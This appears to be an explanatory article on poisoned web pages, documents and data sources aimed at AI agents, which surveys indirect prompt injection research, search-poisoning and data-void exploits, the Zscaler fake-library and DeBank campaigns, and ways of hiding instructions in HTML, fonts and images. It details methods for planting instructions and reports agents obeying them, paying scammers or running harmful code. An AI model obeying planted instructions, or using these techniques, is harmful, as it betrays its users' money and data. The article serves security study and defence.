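# Poisoned web pages, documents and data sources aimed at AI agents

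## What it means to poison a source that AI agents read

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and using tools, such as web search, a browser, an email account or a payment service. Much of what an agent reads is untrusted content, meaning text or data that neither its user nor its developer wrote or checked. A poisoned source is a web page, document, data feed or tool containing content that someone planted to mislead or command the AI systems that read it. The attacker only needs a way to put text where an agent will read it, and does not need access to the agent, the model or the user's computer.

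Planted content comes in two kinds. A planted instruction is text that tells the model reading it to do something its user did not ask for. A planted falsehood is a false or slanted claim that gives no command and works if the model accepts it as true. A defence that only filters out commands will therefore miss planted falsehoods.

### One request, followed through the agent loop

Suppose a program stops with an error message, and its developer asks a coding agent to fix it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and, at the end, the developer's request. The model produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a web search for the error message, the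 software runs the search, appends the results to the prompt and queries the model again. The model then selects a promising result to open, and the software appends the text of that page too. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool. A single request from the developer can involve hundreds of tool calls.

A model's context is all the text it has in front of it at one time. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a page the agent opened at the third step is normally still in the context at the thirtieth, when the model is choosing which command to run. The page also stays there for the user's next request. Once the conversation grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which may or may not include a sentence planted in the page.

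Now suppose one of the search results is a poisoned forum answer. It might contain instructions to AI agents that are unrelated to the error. Or it might recommend fixing the error with a software package that the attacker controls. Udinmwen (2026) reported a similar demonstration in *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection*. Researchers prepared a code repository with no malicious code and kept the harmful part in a DNS record, an entry in the internet's address directory. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the harmful part while trying to fix an error.

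### Why the model cannot reliably tell a request from a page

The context does carry labels. Bolin lists four roles in decreasing order of priority (system, developer, user, assistant), and tool output enters as an item of its own type. But the model receives the labels and everything they enclose as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) identifies this as the root of the problem, because every token passes through the same attention mechanism, which has no built-in way to separate instructions from data.

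David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older flaw in which an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can fix SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, which send the database its command and its data separately, so that the data can never run. A language model doesn't separate the two, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C concludes that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) makes the same point about the telephone network, which once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so that a caller could command the switch by whistling. Sending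 the signals over a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s, fixed the problem.

These arguments from design don't quite settle the matter, because developers train models to respect role labels, and a model might still learn to do so. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well models learn this. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, on identical passages wrapped in different role labels, so that the probes could learn only the differences caused by the labels. They then gave the models text that sounded like a user but was labeled as tool output. The probes mostly classified it as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The probes could predict this before the model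 generated any text, which makes it hard to attribute the result to chance or careless grading.

A second measurement gives weaker support for the same conclusion. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares how Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, represents instruction text and user text at successive layers. The statistical distance between the two is about 0.61 at the input, rises to about 0.91 at layer 8 and then falls steadily through layer 31. The representations therefore become more distinct at first, but part of that distinction is lost before the model produces any output. The test covered only one model and 300 sequences of each kind, which on its own is weak evidence for a claim about a whole family of designs.

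Models seem to have some boundary between instructions and data, but not a dependable one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters, role labels and written warnings useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary. The LLMON method goes further by wrapping each instruction and each piece of data in a typed, numbered block and training the model to carry out only the instructions that an explicit call names. But this behavior is also learned in training, and learned behavior can fail on unfamiliar input. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one "solves" before moving on.

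### Indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection was publicly known before anyone connected it with web pages. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company Preamble disclosed the flaw privately to OpenAI in May 2022, the data scientist Riley Goodside demonstrated it publicly that September, and the programmer Simon Willison named it. At first, most people assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt.

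Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full statement of indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in content it fetches rather than instructions from its user. They attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and a test assistant they built on GPT-4 with search, email, an address book and a memory. For Bing Chat, they put the instructions in invisible comments on a local page and opened it beside the chatbot, so they didn't have to publish live attacks. The planted text got Bing Chat to coax a user into revealing their real name, and it made the test assistant email the attack to the user's contacts. In another trial, the assistant saved part of the attack in its memory and was compromised again when it read that memory after a reset. An attack on code completion was less successful and lost much of its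 effect in larger programs.

The test assistant's tools returned prepared content, so the tests showed what was possible but not how often it would work. Microsoft had guarded Bing Chat against what users typed, so the chatbot ended the session when a user entered a known trick for getting round its rules. The same sort of text still worked when Bing Chat read it on a web page.

### Two neighbouring attacks, and some hard cases

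In direct injection, users knowingly write malicious prompts themselves to get forbidden answers or expose a system's hidden instructions. The user is usually the victim of an indirect injection, and may have asked only for a summary.

A poisoned source affects an agent while it is working. Removing the page protects later agents unless some system has saved a copy. When an attacker instead poisons training data, a developer later trains a model on the planted text, and deleting the original page no longer helps because the model itself has changed. *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues posted on the preprint server SSRN in March 2026, describes the difference as altering the environment rather than the model. The same text can do both. For example, the paper discusses descriptions of a chatbot's "personality" that spread online and then shape the chatbot's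 answers, either because it finds them in a web search or because its developer retrains it on them.

Other cases are harder to classify. Google's sweep of the public web, published in April 2026, found that some site owners had left notes asking AI tools to add relevant context to their summaries. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* gives the example of a note asking the AI to tell users to check the facts for themselves. Google classes such notes as benign but adds that they could easily turn malicious if they inserted misinformation or sent the user to a third party's site. The note is still a planted instruction, because the user asked for a summary and not a caveat. A model that adds a sensible caveat because the page told it to could add a lie for the same reason, so the page counts as poisoned, even if the word seems harsh. The term "planted instruction"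 therefore has to describe how a text works, whether or not it does harm.

The poisoned forum answer is hard to classify for a different reason. "Install this package" is worded as a command, but it also offers the fix the user wanted. It works only if the model believes the package will solve the problem, so it belongs with the falsehoods. Attackers exploit this overlap. Franklin and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which commands worded as helpful guidance for the task made five different agents leak data more than 80% of the time. A rough test for this kind of falsehood is whether a person with the same problem would believe it too.

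Attackers can sometimes poison a source without planting any text in the pages an agent reads. *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (The News International, 2026) describes researchers who got a Fortune 500 company's coding agent to contact their server by registering an unclaimed package name that documentation written for AI agents already pointed to. If the researchers had meant harm, the package would have been the poisoned source. Checking who wrote the documentation would not have helped, because it was written in good faith.

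Users can also introduce poisoned text unknowingly. Greshake and colleagues describe people copying a passage with a hidden instruction from an attacker's site and pasting it into a chatbot. The agent did not fetch the text, which arrives labelled as the user's input. But the user neither wrote nor checked it and could be harmed by it, so this is closer to indirect injection than to direct injection.

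### Lure sites and decoys

The word "honeypot" has two opposite meanings in this field. The older meaning is a defender's trap, such as a fake server that no honest visitor has a reason to touch, so a visit reveals an intruder. Some writers on AI agents use the word for a site that an attacker builds to attract agents. Clearer terms are *lure site* for the attacker's version and *decoy* for a trap that a defender or site owner sets to detect, delay or repel automated visitors.

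Decoys and poisoned sources can use the same technique, but they differ in who set the trap and why. Google found a page with a planted instruction that sent AI readers to a second page, which streamed text without end, apparently to waste their resources. That page is a decoy, even though it works by injection. Many poisoned sources are not lure sites. For example, an attacker can plant a review on a respectable shop's page.

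### From placement to action

A poisoned source does damage only if an attacker places it and an AI agent then finds it, reads it, believes or obeys it, and acts on it.

Placing the malicious text is often the easy part of an attack. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* notes that anyone who can write a public review, post a comment or send a calendar invitation can plant instructions for an agent. Anyone with permission to upload to a company wiki or shared folder can plant them there too.

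The agent then has to find the text. On the web, an attacker can make this more likely through search poisoning, which means manipulating search rankings so that a malicious page appears for chosen queries. Many systems instead search a private document store and give the model the most relevant passages before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They commonly choose those passages by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings.

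Reading is a separate stage because the model may receive different text from what a person sees at the same address. Parts of a page can be invisible on screen, and a server can send different content to different kinds of visitor, which is called cloaking.

Here, "believed" is shorthand for a model treating a planted claim as true, and "obeyed" for it treating a planted instruction as part of the task. The consequences depend on the agent's tools. A model that can only write text will give a bad answer, while one with a mailbox and a payment card can lose money. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, which is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

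Keeping the stages apart also helps in interpreting attack success rates. Researchers usually report this rate as the share of trials in which the model did what the attacker wanted, so it depends heavily on how they define success. Franklin and colleagues cite a benchmark in which simple planted instructions diverted agents at least partly in up to 86% of scenarios, but achieved the attacker's full goal, which is a separate stage, much less often.

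### The six classes of "AI Agent Traps"

Franklin and colleagues sort attacks by the part of the agent's operation that they target, rather than by the order of events. They acknowledge that the classes overlap and that one attack may combine several.

| Class of trap | Target | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Commands sit in parts of a page or media file that software parses and people do not notice |
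| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted wording tilts the model's conclusions, or an innocent framing gets a request past a checking model |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False records enter a document store or the agent's memory, or corrupted examples and feedback steer what it learns while in use |
| Behavioural control | Action | Explicit commands make the agent drop its safeguards, leak data or start a helper agent that serves the attacker |
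| Systemic | Many agents at once | A shared signal, such as a fabricated financial report, pushes similar agents into the same harmful move |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | The agent's output tires or misleads the person who has to approve its work |

The evidence behind the rows is uneven. The paper calls the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes "a more theoretical attack surface", which its authors expect to emerge as economies of agents grow. But The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* quotes a social media post in which Franklin says that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type has a documented proof of concept.

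The paper's wording fits its evidence better than Franklin's post does. Its leading example of cascades among agents is the 2010 stock market "Flash Crash", which involved trading algorithms and no language models. It describes attacks split into harmless-looking fragments across several sources as currently more hypothetical. Its main evidence for attacks on the overseer is one incident report about summarising tools that repeated hidden ransomware commands to users as if they were repair steps. Franklin's post does have some basis in laboratory results, including one in which a single doctored image spread from agent to agent through a large population. But a proof of concept for some version of a trap is far from a working attack on deployed systems. The paper reports no experiments of its own, and its percentages come from many separate studies with different definitions of success.

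### Who plants, and why

Criminals poison sources to get money or data. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security vendor Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

Google's sweep found businesses marketing themselves through pages that urged AI assistants to recommend them over competitors, and one elaborate example looked like the output of an automated search-optimisation product. Poisoning by states is mostly a prediction in the literature. Franklin and colleagues expect states to spread misinformation at scale, and Greshake and colleagues imagined them using planted text to identify journalists or whistle-blowers, but neither paper reports observing this.

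Website operators themselves may be the largest group planting instructions for AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) traced the origin of about 12,000 planted instructions in a public archive of web pages and attributed 80.6% to the operators of the sites. Another 17.6% came from people who supply content to a platform, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% from comments and similar posts. The paper's wider collection included instructions meant to protect content from AI systems, expose automated visitors, disrupt them, or improve somebody's reputation. Much of this is publishers acting against the automated systems that read their pages. However, the 80.6% can include criminals who run lure sites, since they are also site operators. The search also matched known phrasings of commands, so it could not have caught planted falsehoods.

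Google found many hidden notes that only asked AI assistants to change their tone. It also found commands to delete all the files on a user's machine. It attributed most of what it saw to individual site authors running experiments or playing jokes. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work, but an agent that ran one would delete the user's files even if the author was joking.

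## How a poisoned page gets found by agents

The coding agent in the earlier example writes its own search queries rather than pasting in its developer's question. It gets back a short list of results and often writes new queries based on what it has just read. An attacker who wants a page to appear in that list has to make it match the agent's queries.

### From a task to a shortlist of pages

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The researchers also sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models through the developers' interfaces. GPT-5.3 searched the web for 140 of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825, so a poisoned page has far more chances to reach Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the donated conversations, agents condensed long prompts into queries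 that rarely exceeded 15 words. The median number of queries per prompt ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok, and queries returned an average of about 5 to 14 pages, depending on the platform.

Models that reason for longer search differently. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the queries behind ChatGPT's answers. The fast GPT-5.5 setting averaged 1.45 queries per answer and never used the user's exact words. GPT-5.4 Thinking averaged almost 12 queries over about three rounds, and its searches narrowed as it went. In the first round, 25% of its queries used an operator to search a particular website and 1% contained a phrase in quotation marks. In later rounds, those shares rose to 55% and 23%. Narrowing could hurt an attacker, because searching only a company's official site excludes imitations, or help one, because searching for the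 exact name of something obscure leads to whoever published that name.

What an agent reads also affects what it searches for next. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million search requests from agents and found that, on average, 54% of the new terms in a query had already appeared in text the agent had retrieved. A poisoned page that mentions an invented product could therefore lead an agent to search for that product, although the study looked at ordinary traffic, not attacks. Successive searches also return many of the same results, so a page that matches one query is likely to come up again. In 26,482 agent runs analysed in *ITER* (2026), an average of only 3.9 of the top ten results were new from the eighth search onward. *DeepStress* (2026) reports, as an exploratory result, that some agents focused more on sources in their queries after meeting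 untrustworthy documents, while others hardly changed.

The model then chooses from the results. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) put 651 questions about home internet service to a small ChatGPT model through OpenAI's developer interface. On average, it consulted 26 pages per question and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages its own search ranked first, but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. Part of this gap comes from the order alone. When Chen and Koudas gave the model the same eight sources in rotating order, it cited a source in 60% of answers when that source came first and 43% when it came last. The order had no such effect on the Gemini model.

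Citations don't show every page that influenced an answer. Amani and colleagues found that between 14% and 53% of the claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok matched pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. Searches and citations also vary from one run to the next. When Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT the same question twice on the same day, the two sets of search queries shared only 2.7% of their content, and the two sets of cited pages shared 15%. An attacker can therefore make a page more likely to be found, but can't guarantee it a fixed place in the results.

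### Why rare queries are easiest to capture

Those odds are best where few honest pages compete. Researchers call a topic with little or no reliable material online a data void, a term Golebiewski and boyd introduced for ordinary search engines. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created 56 such voids with harmless inventions, such as a reason why small aircraft at an air show are painted red. They published one page on each topic, waited 25 days, and then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always as a cited source.

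The result depended most on where the page was hosted:

| Hosting | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established domain, over six years old | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New site, submitted to Google by hand | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New site, left for search engines to discover | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros show that agents don't find a page that no search engine has indexed, even when it has little or no competition. But submitting a page by hand is free, and for ChatGPT it worked about as well as using an old domain. Each row covers different topics, which may explain some of the differences between rows.

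Made-up claims tied to a recent event were the most likely to succeed, and those tied to conspiracy questions were the least likely. Guerra and colleagues suggest that loaded questions may make the models more cautious, but they did not test this. A sceptical tone had no reliable effect on whether the planted page appeared. It made a warning more likely, but 73% of the answers that cited or used a planted page gave no warning.

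The experiment had no comparison group of well-covered topics, so it shows that sparse topics are easy to capture, but not how much easier they are than well-covered ones. Chen and Koudas provide some indirect evidence by comparing home internet service, which has famous brands, with a niche of little-known software vendors. When ChatGPT cited an outside page that named a vendor, its answer was more likely to name that vendor too. The citation was associated with about 40 times higher odds in the niche market and about four times higher odds in the consumer market. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that a model depends heavily on its search results when it knows almost nothing about a subject. Sparse topics may therefore be easier to capture because the model knows little about them, as well as because few pages compete.

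Guerra and colleagues also assumed that users had already heard the invented term and would include it in their questions. Propagandists can spread such a term through social media. With a coding agent, a line in a project's documentation might be enough to introduce the term, because the agent will look up an unfamiliar name on its own.

### Known routes to visibility

In its basic form, search poisoning means filling a page's title, description and markup with words people are likely to search for, so that the page appears in the results. Repeating keywords may not work well on AI search. In a side experiment on ChatGPT, Guerra and colleagues found that pages stuffed with keywords had about a third the odds of being retrieved, though the estimate was barely statistically significant. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT ranked pages more by how closely they matched a query in meaning than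 by shared words, though neither explained much of the order.

A high Google ranking doesn't guarantee that a page will appear in an agent's search results. In Chen and Koudas's tests, 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries. But some agents take their results straight from Google, so how much a high Google ranking helps a poisoned page depends on which search service the agent uses.

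Lookalike domains use the name of a real organisation with a small misspelling or a different ending. Agents may inadvertently help these sites by adding brand names to their searches. In the home internet study, ChatGPT added a brand the user had not mentioned to 28% of its queries. But this also helps the real company's pages, and Amani and colleagues found that agents tend to cite sites with more traffic, so a new imitation starts at a disadvantage on both counts.

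Structured metadata is a machine-readable summary inside a page that search engines use to identify what the page is, who publishes it and what it sells. The site's owner writes it, so it can name a false publisher. Zscaler suggests that agents may give these fields more weight than ordinary text. Chen and Koudas found no sign that metadata helps a page get cited. Among pages on the same website, those with metadata did no better than those without, and among pages at the same rank, those with metadata did slightly worse. But they studied ordinary commercial pages. Their result suggests that metadata doesn't help a page get found, but it doesn't show whether a false publisher's name influences a model already reading the page.

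The most promising route for an attacker may be to use a platform that already has a good reputation instead of building one for their own site. *Phishing for Agents*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of earlier work, describes how Ang Li and colleagues at Columbia University exploited agents' trust in popular websites by placing malicious links on them.

 

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured how much agents rely on pages that anyone can edit or comment on. They ran 176 questions in 11 topic groups through three open research agents, which write long reports from many searches. Pages written by users, mostly on Reddit, made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved, and the same few pages kept appearing in results for differently worded questions. One video came up for 11 questions comparing products.

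Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack by adding about 13 words to a search result before the agent received it, which kept false content off the live web. For the agent Co-STORM, they altered the user-written page that recurred most often in each topic group. The search returned that page in 61% of runs, and 31% of all reports mentioned the invented product or business. The report cited the altered page whenever the search returned it, so the main obstacle was getting the page returned.

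These figures probably overstate what an attacker could achieve. Zhang and colleagues chose their target pages from the agents' own search records, which an outsider would have to approximate by running searches, and the agents used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. Exposure also varies between products. Gemini Deep Research drew 12% of its citations from user-written pages, but OpenAI Deep Research drew only 0.4%. Amani and colleagues found a similar split in ordinary chatbots, where Reddit and YouTube dominated the results in ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from those in Claude. Even so, several online communities told Zhang and colleagues that people had already targeted them with posts meant to influence AI answers, and that they had changed their moderation in response.

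Code-hosting sites offer the same advantage. Island, a secure-browser vendor, studied a malware campaign on GitHub. Techzine's *Fake GitHub projects lure AI agents into malware* reports about 7,600 malicious repositories in the campaign, more than 1,400 of which posed as AI tools. In a test described in Island's *AgentBaiting*, researchers asked Claude Code to find a free add-on for making cinematic prompts and gave it no link. It searched the web, reached GitHub and opened two repositories, one of them malicious. It recommended the harmless one but presented the other as a legitimate alternative. The agent found a real malicious page through its own search, though this was a single vendor's test and the request closely matched what the malicious repository offered.

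### How far page authors can shift the choice

A growing industry sells advice on getting cited by AI search, called generative engine optimization (GEO). If its techniques work for honest publishers, attackers can use them too. Chen and Koudas tested the usual advice on 158,099 answers collected over 90 days. Pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18% more citations than pages without one. But the advantage disappeared when they compared pages on the same website, because popular sites use such blocks more often and get cited more anyway. Summary boxes, author details and structured metadata followed the same pattern. Pages with a title or paragraph that closely matched the questions people ask still received more citations, about 15% more for each standard deviation of improvement in the match.

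All the page features combined explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages on the same site. How often ChatGPT's own search returned a page, and how high it ranked the page, explained 32%. Part of that 32% is inevitable, because ChatGPT cited only pages it had retrieved. The result shows that selection happens in the search step, but not what drives it. Chen and Koudas concede that the ranking depends on signals they could not observe, and an attacker can't observe them either. Search positions also change over time, so ChatGPT's citations in one fortnight were a poor guide to its citations ten weeks later.

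Guerra and colleagues got a similar result with planted pages. They gave 46 of their 56 pages the five features that had looked most useful in their side experiment, including statistics, citations and an early summary, and left them out of the other ten. The features made no significant difference. The test could rule out a doubling of the odds, but not a smaller effect.

A page's author has more influence once the page has reached the model. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) placed fabricated pages directly into the search results of agents built on 13 models and counted how often the agents recommended the attacker's product or service. The rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, the attack succeeded 39% of the time with one fabricated source, 55% with two different sources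 and 77% with three. Repeating the same source or changing its position in the results made almost no difference. The position result fits Chen and Koudas's finding that order did not affect Gemini. Several pages that are easy to make and appear independent may therefore help an attacker more than one page at the top of the results.

The best-known figure in this field comes from the paper that named generative engine optimization (GEO), by Aggarwal and colleagues, which first appeared in 2023 and reported visibility gains of "up to 40%". Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, explains that the experiment gave GPT-3.5 five pages for each question and rewrote one of them. Adding quotations raised that page's share of the answer, weighted by position, from 19.3% to 27.2%. Because the model was given the page, the experiment could not show whether rewriting helps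 a page get found. Martinez reviewed 45 studies and found none that demonstrated a stable effect on being found across platforms and over time.

### A fake library and a fake finance site

The two campaigns that Zscaler reported in July 2026 combine several of these routes. The first used a site posing as documentation for a Python library, a package of reusable code. The site's markup was full of terms that a developer might search for when installing the library or fixing an error, and Zscaler shows the site at the top of a page of search results. The site had little honest material to compete with because the library was itself part of the fraud. But an agent would have no reason to look for the library unless it had come across the name. It could find the name on the attacker's GitHub account, which held ten repositories linking to similar sites, including one named after the library.

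The site claimed that an error would go away once the developer bought a $3 licence key. It repeated this claim in its structured metadata and in text hidden from human visitors, and offered payment by card or in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Anyone who paid in cryptocurrency received a fake key. People who opened the page in a browser saw the same demand, so the scam targeted people as well as agents. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the related sites asked for small payments for things such as settling copyright disputes or downloading market analyses.

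The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, from a lookalike domain. The page included search terms such as the brand's name with "login", and its metadata listed the real DeBank domain as the publisher. Hidden text instructed AI systems to treat the imitation as the authoritative site and rank it first, citing invented trust scores. These instructions can only work after a model has read them, so they don't help the page get retrieved unless the search service also uses a language model to rank its results.

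### What the test on 26 models shows

Zscaler built an agent to test both sites and ran it with 26 models. For the fake library, the agent had tools for browsing and paying, no spending limit and instructions in its prompt to work independently. It ran in a sealed test environment with no real money. Four models made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

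Both Llama models date from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, so three of the four were old by the time of the report. Gemini 3 Flash was newer, and Chen and colleagues also found it the easiest to sway. Zscaler gives one verdict per model and no success rate, so it's unclear whether the other 22 would refuse every time. Zscaler also doesn't say whether the agent found the site by searching or was given its address, so the test is evidence about what happens after an agent finds a page.

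The missing spending limit probably mattered less than it seems. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attacker may have kept the price low to stay within the limits people set for their agents. A $20 cap would not have stopped a $3 payment, but requiring a person to approve every payment, as Banker recommends, could have.

For the DeBank imitation, Zscaler removed the payment tool, gave the models the text of web pages and asked which addresses they could trust for DeBank. The answers depended on what else the models had to read:

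- With the official DeBank site included, none of the 26 models trusted the imitation.
- With other web pages but not the official site, GPT-5.4 trusted it.
- With the imitation alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 trusted it.

The headline figure of two models in 26 therefore combines one failure from each of two different conditions. GPT-5.4 failed when it had other pages to compare but passed when it had none, which is odd but could be chance, since no repeated runs are reported. Asking the models to judge whether sites were trustworthy may also have made them more careful than they would be when a user just wants to log in.

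The first condition is the most informative. DeBank has a genuine site, and an ordinary search for the brand would probably return it alongside the imitation. The fake library has no genuine site that a model could compare it with. The models had different tasks in the two tests, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is consistent with the research on data voids.

Neither campaign has a confirmed victim among AI agents. The Ethereum wallet in the first campaign had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and SC Media confirms that no payment matched the price. Zscaler suggests that the attacker may have used the same address in earlier fraud. Someone could still have paid by card, since card payments would not show up in the wallet and Zscaler reports nothing about them. Any payment could also have come from a person who fell for the visible version of the page.

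Later accounts made the findings sound stronger. SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments* reports that two models misjudged the DeBank imitation but leaves out the conditions under which they did. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, cites Zscaler's work, refers to "financial losses" and classes the harm as realised. The only agent payments Zscaler documented were simulated ones in its own sandbox. The entry is labelled as AI-generated and as not representing the OECD's official views, so it should not count as independent evidence that anyone lost money. Zscaler's wording may have encouraged the mistake, since its report describes the sandbox results as "demonstrating measurable real-world impact".

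*SafeSearch* (2025) mentions another incident in which bad search results cost money. An AI service returned unsafe code from unreliable pages, which led to losses of thousands of dollars.

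## Text that machines read and people do not see

When an agent opens a search result, its software fetches the page and converts it into input for the model. That input can differ from what a person sees in a browser. Whether a hidden instruction reaches the model depends on where the attacker put it and how the software converts the page.

### How a page becomes model input

A web server replies to a request with headers and a body. The headers are short technical fields that a browser uses but never displays. The body is usually HTML, which contains the page's text along with tags for headings and links, comments left by programmers, descriptions of images for blind readers, and metadata for search engines. The browser applies styling rules that set each element's size, colour and position, or stop it from appearing. It also runs scripts, which can add or remove text. The result is the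 rendered page that a person sees.

An agent's software can take its input from several points in this process. It can give the model the raw response with its headers, only the HTML, the text with the tags stripped out, or a screenshot of the rendered page. It can also use the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers build for screen readers. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) prints an example from a forum page, where the planted instruction is one of the items in a numbered list of links, headings and passages of text.

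*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* gave its test agents the accessibility tree because full HTML quickly fills many models' contexts. Adding a screenshot made no significant difference to how often attacks succeeded. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 9 of 104 runs with the tree alone and in 11 of 105 runs with both.

The table shows which text normally reaches the model in each form. The column for extracted text assumes a simple extractor that ignores the styling rules.

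| Where the text is | Raw response | HTML | Extracted text | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response header | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Comment in the page's code | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Description attached to an image | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Block that the styling rules switch off | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Text in the same colour as its background | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
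| Lettering inside a picture | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Scripts can add text to a web page. An agent that controls a full browser receives this text, but software that fetches the page without running its scripts does not.

Extracting the text from a page also removes the evidence that a passage was hidden, because it strips out the tags. Khodayari and colleagues tested this with 100 real web pages, each with a different planted instruction, and asked 13 models to summarise four versions of each page. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs on extracted text, 1.1% on HTML, 1.1% on a snapshot of the rendered page and 0.2% on the raw response. They attribute the difference to markup, which shows the model that a passage is in a comment or an invisible block, whereas in plain text the passage looks like part of the article.

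The low rates for the longer forms make models look more resistant than they are. Models failed to produce a usable summary in about 20% of runs on HTML and 26% on raw responses because the input was too long for some of them, and these failures aren't evidence of resistance. The rate for extracted text may also understate how often models follow instructions they read. The collection the sample was drawn from includes many instructions in headers, which can't reach a model that receives only the page's text.

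### The main ways of hiding text

The simplest way to hide text from people is to put it where browsers don't display it, such as in a header, a comment, an image description or a block hidden by the page's styling rules. Franklin and colleagues cite an experiment on 280 web pages in which instructions planted in such places changed 15% to 29% of AI-generated summaries, depending on the model.

Other text is displayed, but people cannot see it because it matches the background colour, is too small to read, lies beyond the edge of the screen or sits underneath another element. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, points out that white text on a white background was already used to manipulate search rankings 25 years ago. Site authors often combine methods. The combination Khodayari and colleagues found most often was tiny text in the background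 colour, covered by another element.

A less obvious way to hide text is to alter a font. A font file tells the computer which shape to draw for each character, so an altered font can display one sentence while the underlying characters spell another. The reader sees a normal sentence, with no suspicious blank space around it. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), which presents a benchmark for hidden instructions in PDF files, describes this mismatch between the displayed letters and the characters that software extracts. Attackers can also use special Unicode characters that have codes but no visible shape.

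Agents that work from screenshots avoid most of these tricks but are open to others. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) studied phone agents by overlaying the screen with text too faint for people to notice. It tested six vision models at different levels of faintness and concluded that the weakness is widespread. This part of the study measured whether the models could read the text, and a model that reads an instruction may not obey it.

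An image or recording can also carry an instruction without containing any words. Franklin and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers made small changes to pictures and sound files. When a user asked an innocent question about one of the files, the model followed the attacker's instruction instead. Franklin and colleagues group this with steganography, which hides data in the least important digits of each pixel's colour. But an agent normally needs a program to extract data hidden that way, and could not read the instruction just by looking at the picture.

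Franklin and colleagues also propose a class called syntactic masking, in which formatting symbols, such as those in Markdown, hide a command. For example, a security filter might check a link's address but miss an instruction in the link's text. They acknowledge that evidence for this class is limited. The experiment they cite used white and tiny text, so it provides little evidence about formatting symbols.

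### Six instructions on a page about bins

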